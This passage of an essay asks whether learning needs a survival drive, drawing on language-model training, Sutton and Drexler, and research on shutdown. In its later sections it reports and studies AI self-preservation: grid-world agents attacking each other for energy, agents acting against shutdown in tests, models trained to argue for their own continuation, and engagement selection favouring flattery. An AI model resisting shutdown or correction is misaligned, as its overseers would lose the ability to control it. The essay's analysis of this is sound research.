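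Freestone also argues that a system must continue to exist before it can achieve anything else. That makes existence a precondition rather than a goal. A scheduling program needs electricity, but it can run for years because its owner pays the bill. In Freestone's own example, an AI becomes immensely powerful while making paper clips, destroys humanity, and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. The AI has no drive to keep itself going, but it pursues its goal very successfully until the power fails.

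## Language models trained without a stake in their own survival

Tierra's programs had to copy themselves to stay in memory, but a large language model does not have to do anything comparable. Engineers start with a network that produces gibberish and adjust it until it writes well. Language models are therefore a good test of the broadest survival claim, that a system learns nothing unless its own existence is at stake.

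### Predicting the next token

In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage from a book or a web page and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then checks which token did come next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the error, or loss, is:

loss = −ln *p*

Suppose the passage is "The kettle began to" and the next word is "whistle". If the network gave "whistle" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The procedure then slightly changes the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, to make "whistle" more likely. Raising the probability to 0.25 would lower the loss to 1.39. The network learns very little from one such correction, but to keep lowering its loss over trillions of tokens from novels, textbooks and computer programs, it has to learn a good deal of grammar, physics and programming.

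A language model's training signal comes from its training text. The loss function has no term for whether the network will exist tomorrow, so the procedure would change the weights in exactly the same way even if the developer planned to delete the model as soon as training ended.

### Attempting tasks

A network that predicts text well can still be bad at solving problems, so companies add a stage of reinforcement learning. The network attempts a maths problem or a programming task, and a program checks the result. In one common method, the network makes several attempts at the same problem, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The procedure makes the tokens in the correct attempts more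 likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences.

If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the network learns nothing. Training on text prediction therefore has to come first, because a network with a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem will almost never get a reward. If prediction training has raised that chance to one in ten, at least one of the eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time.

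At this stage the checking program supplies the reward, and engineers choose the tasks. A wrong answer changes the weights, and then the network gets another problem. The reward does not depend on how long the network will last.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy adds a third influence in *The space of minds* (2025). Companies increasingly test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the versions that bring people back each day. This is a selection pressure, since unpopular versions disappear. But it favours whatever pleases users, including flattery, and would favour a model that cheerfully accepted being replaced if users liked that.

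Karpathy also gives a reason to think survival pressure is useful. An animal has to cope with many kinds of problems, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution pushes towards general ability. A language model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one because failure doesn't end its existence. His example of such a failure is miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". If he is right, learning without survival pressure may be more uneven, though training on a wider range of tasks might also correct that.

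### What the training refutes

Language models learn without a survival drive, so learning doesn't require one. The spam filter supports the same conclusion, but a defender of the survival claim could dismiss it as too simple to matter and would have a harder time dismissing a system that writes working software.

A better reply is that the model's knowledge comes from text written by people, who did have something at stake. They had reasons to find out which mushrooms are poisonous and how to build a bridge that stays up. On this view, language models show that knowledge can pass to a learner with no needs, but not that it could have arisen without anyone's needs. This is a fair limit on the evidence from text prediction, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning, where a network can find a solution that was in none of its training texts and a program can confirm that it works.

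Learning without a drive may also be inefficient. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), estimates that models usually train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. He also points out that a network learns little from a reward at the end of a long task. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.01 bits on average if the network succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Animals learn far more from the same amount of experience, but Patel's explanation is that they learn from everything they observe as well as from rewards. That difference needn't involve a fear of death.

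### Sutton's objection

After release, a model usually answers users without further change to its weights. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks this shows a basic fault in the approach. Patel interviewed him about it at length in *Richard Sutton* (2025).

Sutton thinks learning should go on during a system's ordinary life, so the system needs a way to tell, as it goes along, whether it did the right thing. "Without a goal," he says, "there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse." For a reinforcement learner, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton argues that a language model has no way to tell, because it learned from examples of what people wrote, and ordinary life doesn't provide such examples.

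Suppose a chatbot recommends a tight train connection and the traveller misses the second train. When she tells the chatbot, it apologises, but it may recommend the same connection to the next traveller. According to Sutton, the model had no real prediction of what would follow from its advice, because an unexpected outcome doesn't change the model.

Patel objected that a language model does have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a goal because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. Both seem partly right. Next-token prediction is only a training objective, but it does provide a standard by which some predictions are better than others.

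Sutton's own account of learning suggests that an agent judges predictions and outcomes by different standards. His ideal agent has a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a component that works out its present situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. He says the agent learns the transition model from everything it observes, with reward as only a small part. A prediction that the agent will miss a train connection is therefore right or wrong whatever the agent wants, but the agent needs a goal to decide whether missing the train is bad.

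So a system could continue learning how the world works without a goal, as long as something kept comparing its predictions with events and correcting the system. The proposal to build a scientific AI without goals raises the question of whether it could also make discoveries that way. The system needs a goal when it has to choose among actions.

Sutton doesn't ask for a survival drive. When Patel asked what the reward should be, Sutton called it arbitrary. It could be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better, which is a form of intrinsic motivation. Anyone who cites Sutton to support the survival claim has to add a premise he rejects, that the goal must be continued existence.

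Sutton also answers the worry that a distant goal is too weak to guide daily learning. Suppose a founder will be paid only if she sells her company in ten years. She estimates her chance of success at 5%, then signs an important customer and raises the estimate to 8%. In *temporal-difference learning*, a method he helped to develop, that increase immediately reinforces whatever she did to win the customer. The value function, which here is her estimate of success, turns one remote reward into many small ones, none of which has to involve survival.

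### Replies to Sutton

Patel's main reply is that imitation and reinforcement learning are not really opposites. He describes text prediction as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the network guesses one token and gets a reward based on the probability it had assigned to the correct one. More importantly, imitation gives the network a starting point for learning by trial and error. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, but they could not have started from scratch, because a network learns nothing when all its attempts fail.

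Sutton accepts that maths is different, because there a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He doubts the success will extend to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions instead of calculating them. He also thinks starting from human knowledge tends to go wrong in practice. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which build in human knowledge eventually lose to methods that can use more computing power. Patel points out that AlphaGo began with records of human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero later surpassed it without them. The example supports both men, since the human data did no great harm but proved unnecessary.

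Karpathy questions Sutton's comparison with animals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy thinks animals don't start from scratch, because they inherit much from evolution, and that they use reinforcement learning mainly for things like motor skills. But Mowshowitz thinks people also learn intellectual skills through reinforcement. If Karpathy is right about evolution, text prediction is a rough substitute for what an animal inherits, and a lack of lifelong learning is a separate problem.

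Some of the disagreement comes from having different examples in mind. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* notes that Patel was thinking of science and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of infants. An infant has to learn to move its own body, which no one else can do for it, whereas a mathematician starts with what others have written.

Patel concedes that language models do not learn continually on the job and that people build the tasks the models practise on. These are the parts of the objection that matter most for open-ended learning. He suspects that engineers could add continual learning to existing models, for example by letting a model decide when to train itself on something it has seen, but he is unsure how well this would work.

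### Learning after release

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a useful way to describe what is missing. At stage *n*, a learner has weights θₙ and may also keep a state *s*ₙ outside the weights, such as written notes. An update rule *U*ₙ uses new experience *e*ₙ to change them:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

A released chatbot typically doesn't update its weights, θ. It can still adapt to what a user tells it within a conversation and keep notes for later. Sutton's traveller might get better advice next time if the system had saved a note about the missed train. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed don't think notes are enough, because they hold that forming new concepts requires changing the weights.

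*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests how far an agent can get with fixed weights and a memory. Without memory, an agent using the language model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of single attempts at 97 tasks. Its success rate rose to 10.3% with a kind of memory labelled "experience" and to 17.0% with another labelled "instruction". Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with instruction and 5 with experience. However, it kept only 65% of the solutions it had already found when using instruction, compared with 88% when using experience, and neither kind of memory raised the share of tasks it solved on all four attempts. Its success rate reached 28.9% when it read a memory built by another model, Sonnet, but this was still far from mastering its job.

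Changing the weights can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning damages old learning. Suppose a network with two weights outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and starts with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. It has learned to answer 1 when the inputs are (1, 0). It now has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 1), but it answers 1, an error of 2. Training changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a *step size*.

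| Step sizes for *w*₁ and *w*₂ | New weights | Answer to the new question (should be 3) | Answer to the old question (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 1.04 and 1.96 | 3 | 1.04 |

The network ruins the old answer when it learns the new one with equal step sizes, but barely disturbs it if the weight that already holds useful knowledge has a small step size. Sutton wants a system to learn a separate step size for every weight. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he also describes *continual backprop*, which keeps adding new units with random weights because a network that trains for a long time loses its initial variety and becomes worse at learning.

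Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. This is an optimistic source, because he and Javed were talking to an investment firm and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. He was more cautious in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he said that reliable continual learning did not exist yet and that this was the main reason he had no large-scale example of his design to show (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

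*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another and were tested on whether they could still use the earlier ones. Sometimes a model stopped using a fact but still gave it a higher probability than before training. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to use facts the model still retains, much as Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats knew more than their runs showed. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that updates a model from feedback while people use it, and has the model rehearse stored experiences to use them efficiently.

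Some commercial models already change after release. Javed cites two models from the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users and then updates the weights in one large batch. This reduces forgetting because no single example dominates the update. But a user can't teach her own copy something other users don't need.

Companies also have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification. Safety reviews and tests apply to one set of weights, so an operator who changes the weights can no longer rely on them. A company might therefore freeze its models even if they could keep learning without forgetting anything.

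Released models stop learning because nobody runs the update, or because the update does too much damage. Neither obstacle looks like a missing survival drive. A model with a strong survival drive would still overwrite old knowledge if its update rule were poor, and its owner might still freeze it to keep its safety review valid.

### Problems that a system sets itself

Solving forgetting would let a system keep what it learned, but the system would still need new things to learn. Sutton proposes that the system create its own problems. In the MIT lecture he showed a video of a baby with some toys. The baby seemed to be working out whether it could make a sound happen again, a problem no one had given it.

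His design, OaK, turns this into a procedure. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk at a machine-learning conference, lists five steps, which the baby can illustrate:

1. The agent constructs a feature, such as "the toy is rattling".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that achieves the subtask, such as picking up the toy and shaking it.
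4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model, which can lead to new features and new subtasks.

The agent would set these problems in pursuit of a reward that someone else may have chosen, so it would have a standing goal but no fixed list of tasks. OaK is still a plan, but if it worked, it would be a strong case of open-ended learning without a survival drive.

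A language model can also write problems for its own training if a program can check the answers. Suppose the model writes a programming problem and attempts it eight times. An engineer could give it no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of attempts that fail. A problem it solved twice would earn 0.75. As the model improved, it would have to write harder problems to earn the same reward. This resembles a reward for learning progress and has the same weakness, which is that a problem's difficulty doesn't indicate whether it is worth solving.

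Javed raises a more practical doubt about artificially generated training data. If all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday, he asks, who would decide which data was good? His interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested checking which data improved the model most. That works once someone has decided how to measure improvement. Javed's question is about how companies work now, though, and isn't a reason to think they couldn't hand more of these decisions to a model.

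### Open problems from Paul Erdős

Mathematics provides the clearest recent evidence on whether a model first trained to imitate people can discover something people didn't know. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting.

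Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September, for five models on 68 problems. Each model could try each problem only once, spending no more than $300 and 72 working hours on it. It had mathematical software and an offline collection of older papers, but no internet access. It also had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, after 15 hours and $218, and proved another after 16 hours and $247. The other four models solved none.

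Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, and failed at most of the others between two and five times. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The extra solutions don't count towards Astra's score, but they suggest that larger budgets and repeated attempts make some difference.

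By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, under any conditions, so it can't be compared with the 2 from the fixed-budget run. Many of the solutions were in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. Later models may also have been trained on published solutions, which the first five models could not have been.

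The low scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because the proofs had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Translating that proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore find the right idea and still run out of money before formalising it.

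Only two of the 68 problems were solved, but that is enough to refute the claim that a system with nothing at stake can only repeat what people have written. Bloom required that a solution to any of these problems would merit publication in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The proofs also meet Hughes and colleagues' two conditions over a short stretch, since mathematicians had not seen them before and can learn from them.

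In this test, the system worked for 16 hours because Epoch AI's software kept prompting it to continue until it had a valid proof or ran out of time or money. The work stopped when the budget ran out. A human mathematician persists out of ambition, curiosity or stubbornness, but here a loop in a program was enough.

### Finding an answer and choosing a question

Erdős posed these problems, Bloom chose them and Epoch AI set them. Astra solved some of them but did not choose them, and choosing good problems also takes skill. Bloom's site lists 1,217 problems, and many of those that AI or people have solved turned out to be fairly easy once someone tried. It took an expert in the field to decide which of the 652 open problems were important, and Epoch AI acknowledges that Bloom's selection is highly subjective.

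OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, shows the same division inside an AI company. It announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using the equivalent of 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. But "people still set our research priorities", and they also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

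OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. The agents also needed help with longer tasks. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company calls them preliminary. The share of tokens is also a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since "stop the experiment" takes far fewer tokens than the code for running it. And people may choose to keep control of research priorities, for safety or out of habit, even if a model could choose well. The report therefore shows who sets research priorities at OpenAI, but not whether a model would be able to set them.

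A mathematician could also ask a model to propose ten new problems and pick the best one. The model would then choose what to look for, but still at someone's request. Researchers could test its judgement by mixing its problems with ones from mathematicians and asking experts, without revealing the source, which were worth a year's work. To test for self-directed agency, they would have to leave a system running without instructions and see whether it took up such a problem and stayed with it. Neither the Erdős test nor OpenAI's report measures either ability.

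### Drexler on systems that respond when asked

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that it is a mistake to expect a capable AI system to start projects of its own, and that people who expect this are extending to AI what they have seen in animals. Every animal descends from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so all its abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction. In machine learning, weights, network designs, training methods and data are selected for how well they do the tasks, and no step selects a system for keeping itself in existence.

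Drexler calls what this process tends to produce *responsive agency*. A system with responsive agency applies its abilities when someone gives it a task or a role. In this respect it resembles the apathetic patients who perform well when asked, although, unlike them, it has not lost a drive it once had. He points out that such a system can do without several things an organism needs. It can stop existing between tasks, because its owner can restart it, and it can improve without modifying itself, because engineers can update it.

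Continued learning need not involve a lasting individual either. Drexler describes a fleet of machines that pool what they learn, much like Branwen's robots with their shared network. If one robot finds out that a bridge is slippery and is then scrapped, the others can still learn to avoid the bridge. This directly challenges the idea that long-term learning requires a learner concerned about its own future.

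Boudry, who with Friederich compared AI systems to domesticated animals, draws on Drexler in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow, context-dependent goals of digital systems. He expects a language model to sit idle for ever if nobody asks it anything.

A chatbot does sit idle between messages, but this may be due more to the program around the model than to the model. The software runs the network when a message arrives and stops when the reply is complete. With a different program around it, such as Epoch AI's, the same kind of network works through the night. If an engineer can end the idleness with a few lines of code, it is weak evidence about the model. Readers of Boudry's essay also objected that agents already pursue goals over longer periods than chatbots did, and that this trend may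 continue. Longer tasks don't by themselves give a system goals of its own, though, since the instruction still comes from outside.

Drexler has a better explanation of why language models sometimes seem to want things. They learn from text by people who valued their lives, sought power and made long-term plans, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He calls this the *mimicry channel*. A model trained on thousands of stories in which threatened characters plead for their lives can write a convincing plea without any need that builds up or that pleading relieves. Drexler believes that such patterns depend more on context than an organism's drives do, and are easier to change.

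He writes that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that some may come to protect themselves. He mentions three routes to such behavior: imitation, reinforcement learning in an environment, and designs that maintain a goal over time. He calls the result *contingent agency* because it depends on how people build and train a system. He adds that a system trained to win a game has not learned to want to play it.

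This concession limits what his argument can establish. A single way of building capable systems without a survival drive would refute the claim that intelligence or learning requires one, and language models seem to provide it. But companies may prefer to build systems that pursue long-term goals because customers will pay for them. Karpathy, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, even says that researchers should make these systems somewhat more animal-like over time.

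The origin of a behaviour also matters less if the behaviour is dangerous, and language-model agents have sometimes acted in tests as if to avoid shutdown. But whether Drexler's explanation is right affects the remedy. If the behaviour comes from imitation, removing stories about self-preservation from the training text should weaken it. If it comes from learning that a system can't finish its task once switched off, it should return when engineers train the system on long tasks, whatever text it was trained on.

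## Self-preserving behaviour that was not designed in

A survival drive may be a result of learning rather than a requirement for it. A system could first become good at pursuing goals and then protect itself in order to achieve them. In a mild case, Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in Breakout, apparently because a restart offered them little that was new.

### Why a coffee robot would resist shutdown

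The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. His example was a chess robot, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) he predicted that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the better-known version by Stuart Russell, another computer scientist: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". For a robot on its way to a café across the street, the steps are:

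1. The robot has a goal, which is to get coffee to the office.
2. It predicts what each possible action would lead to, and takes the one most likely to achieve the goal.
3. If someone switches the robot off, or a truck flattens it, the coffee won't arrive.
4. The robot therefore gives a low rating to any action that leads to its shutdown or destruction.
5. If it can prevent its shutdown at little cost, it does so.

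Omohundro calls self-preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, not an internal state like hunger.

A small calculation helps to show when the argument works. Let *p* be the probability that someone switches the robot off on the way, *R* the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot keeps running, and *S* the chance that it arrives if the robot is off. Then:

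chance of coffee = (1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × *S*

Suppose that *R* is 0.9, *S* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, which gives a 45% chance of coffee. If the robot lowers *p* to 0.1 by locking a door, the chance rises to 81%. But if a second robot would fetch the coffee just as well, *S* is also 0.9 and locking the door does not change the chance. If the second robot is better and *S* is 0.95, the first robot would serve its goal slightly better by switching itself off.

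David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers such cases. Under its assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what would happen after one. Omohundro also recognised that a system's goal can outlive the system. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that systems can guard against destruction by copying themselves or by creating other agents that pursue the same goals.

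The argument therefore holds only if the robot is acting on a goal that extends past the moment of shutdown, and success depends on this robot still running. Once the coffee is on the desk, *R* and *S* are both 1, and a robot with no other errands has no reason to keep anyone away from the switch unless it also has a survival drive.

The robot must also be able to predict its own shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that, on Omohundro's reasoning, we would have to fear even simple chess algorithms. An ordinary chess program only compares board positions, which don't include its power switch. The objection is right about such programs but doesn't apply to a robot that can predict what happens when someone reaches for its switch.

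Even that robot may have other goals. Thorstad points out that self-preservation can help with one goal but conflict with the agent's goals as a whole. If the coffee robot valued its owner's permission as much as half a cup of coffee, locking the door without permission would lose it the equivalent of 0.5 cups and gain it only 0.36, so it would leave the door open. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes a related distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, between the claim that power is useful for many goals and the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The same distinction applies to staying switched on.

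### Drexler's reply

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts the argument for systems that act on final goals, which he takes to be long-term by definition. He objects that many writers drop this condition and apply the argument to any sufficiently intelligent system. A language model that has no goal of fetching coffee can still reason correctly that a coffee-fetching robot should keep clear of trucks.

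He adds that a single kind of capable system that people can keep under control would refute the claim that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous. This is a good answer to Omohundro's claim about advanced systems "of any design", but companies may still build systems that meet the condition.

The goal also doesn't have to be very long-term. If a job takes ten hours and someone wants to stop it after five, the goal already extends past the shutdown. A language model that works overnight on a proof meets that part of the condition, though it may still do nothing to keep itself running.

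### A grid where agents run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, a model received a text description of the nearby squares and chose its agent's next action. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and producing offspring used 150, while reaching an energy source added 50. Agents could also send messages, give energy to their neighbours, or attack them and take their energy.

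Although the prompt didn't instruct the agents to survive or suggest a strategy, it stated that if an agent's energy dropped below zero, "you die and are removed from the world", and that agents could "attack and kill" others for their energy. A status report gave each agent's age as "steps survived" and listed its descendants and any agents that had attacked it. The model also had to describe its thoughts and feelings at every step. A person given this prompt would probably guess that the point was to stay alive.

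Agents foraged with every model, and they collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave coordinates instead of a text map. GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In larger groups, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared little. When energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit of 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the rich areas, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Agents of both models would have died without energy, so the threat of death can't explain why only the GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

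Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests. In the first, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no energy anywhere else. An attack could only postpone the attacker's death, but the agents couldn't know this because they saw only nearby squares. In the second, the prompt told an agent to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and the prompt warned the agent that it would die soon after stepping on the poison.

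| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
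| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, but the table supports this only weakly. An agent with a strong survival drive should both fight for energy and avoid poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but mostly refused to enter the poison. Only GPT-4o behaved in both tests as an agent with a strong survival drive should. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have a weak drive that gives way to instructions, but such a drive would interfere little with its task.

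The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and their averages for sharing fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five under the ordinary prompt and in one when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

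Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. The opposite reading seems at least as plausible. Both versions had the same rules and the same consequences for running out of energy, so if the sentence did matter, GPT-4o was responding to the kind of story it was in.

### Later simulations

No independent group seems to have published a replication by October 2026. Masumori, Ikegami and colleagues followed the grid experiment with *OpenLife*, in which six language-model agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget and counted as dead if it ran out of money. One agent was using most of its daily budget by waking every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent rewrote its self-description around a message to "the next self who wakes up".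 The agents also changed their strategies when their attempts to earn money failed.

*OpenLife* can't show whether self-preservation arises without being designed in, because the researchers organised the agents around their own persistence. They also removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged it, including a clause against self-preservation. They describe the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

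In other simulations, agents have failed to preserve themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies meant to run for 15 days. The one with GPT-5-mini agents lasted only seven because, in Fortune's words, they "forgot to prioritize their own survival". In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy for every token they generate and stop when they run out. When the incentives favoured cooperation, agents began donating energy to restart others, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result. How strongly language models act to preserve themselves evidently depends on the model and the setting.

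### Imitation, reasoning or a trained drive

Some models have also acted against shutdown in tests, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario's design.

Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that the agents imitate human writing, which Drexler calls the mimicry channel. One agent announced its attack in words that could come from a film: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." However, they found similar behaviour in preliminary trials when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, so the behaviour doesn't depend on that phrase. The milder prompts presumably still told agents that they could die.

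Instrumental reasoning explains the attacks less well, because agents in the two-agent test had no task for which they needed to survive. A model may have assumed that survival was the task, since the prompt could easily be read that way. In the poison test the agents did have a task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to hold back, because its only chance of reaching it was to cross the poison. Some agents counted as hesitating may have been looking for a way round, since Masumori and Ikegami included sideways steps near the poison. The agents that went in probably died before they reached the treasure, because models that always followed the task got about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route.

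Training could also turn self-preservation from a means into an end. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on. For a robot rewarded for delivering coffee, a charged battery has high value because the robot needs power to make deliveries. If the robot learns to treat value as reward, having a charged battery becomes rewarding in itself, and the robot may guard its charger even when nobody wants coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent whose goal is to shut down, as a person wants it to. The agent treats the value of steps towards shutdown as reward, so it has an incentive to stay on and keep collecting reward for taking those steps.

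Researchers have deliberately produced a self-preserving disposition. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving, for example because shutdown would destroy accumulated context and leave work unfinished. The models then discussed shutdown or replacement with another model for up to eight turns in 36 scenarios, and the self-preserving arguments carried over. A judge scored one conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, finding clear advocacy but no refusal or deception.

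This experiment also makes it harder to separate imitation from a trained drive, because the disposition came from imitating text. Ordinary training may have a similar effect. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But the finding rests on questionnaire answers, which a model can give without having a motive.

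Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the cause is imitation | If the cause is instrumental reasoning | If the cause is a trained drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same rules without talk of death or killing | Self-preservation weakens | No change | Little change |
| Let another system finish the task equally well | Depends on the story | Self-preservation stops | It continues |
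| Shut the system down after the task is complete | Depends on the story | No resistance | Resistance |
| Test the network after text prediction, before reinforcement learning | Already present | Present if the network can plan | Absent or weaker |

The best evidence for a survival drive would be a system that still protected itself when the wording was neutral, its task was finished and it had nothing else to do. Any one of these conditions alone could mislead, because a model might protect itself despite neutral wording if it recognised the situation anyway, or after finishing a task if it expected another one.

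*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a more direct test for self-interest by Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another, sometimes in the role of the software in use and sometimes in the role of the proposed replacement. If it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent costs when it would take over, concern for the task can't explain the difference. The model could still be imitating people, who argue in much the same way when their own jobs are at risk.

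### Leaving the drive out

A system can protect itself even if its engineer did not design in a survival drive, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the system is imitating its training text, different text might help. If it protects itself as a means to some other goal, the engineer could limit how long that goal lasts or make sure that another system can take over, so that shutdown would not hinder the goal. If training has produced a survival drive, the training itself would need to change. These measures may make a system less useful. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that we need better evidence of how far systems resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss.

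Self-preserving behaviour in a system doesn't mean the system needed it to learn. GPT-4o had learned to write, plan and use coordinates before researchers put it on a grid where it could die. The threat of death didn't change its weights, and each agent carried forward only a short record of its last three steps.

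## The Scientist AI proposal: a learner designed to have no goals

A system can protect itself as a means to a goal only if it has a goal, so one way to prevent this behaviour is to build a learner without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a learner, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads the work. He and his colleagues want to build a machine that explains the world without trying to change it.

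The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into three parts. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is its preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is its ability to learn and reason. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates the chance of rain needn't prefer rain to sunshine. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only possible action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

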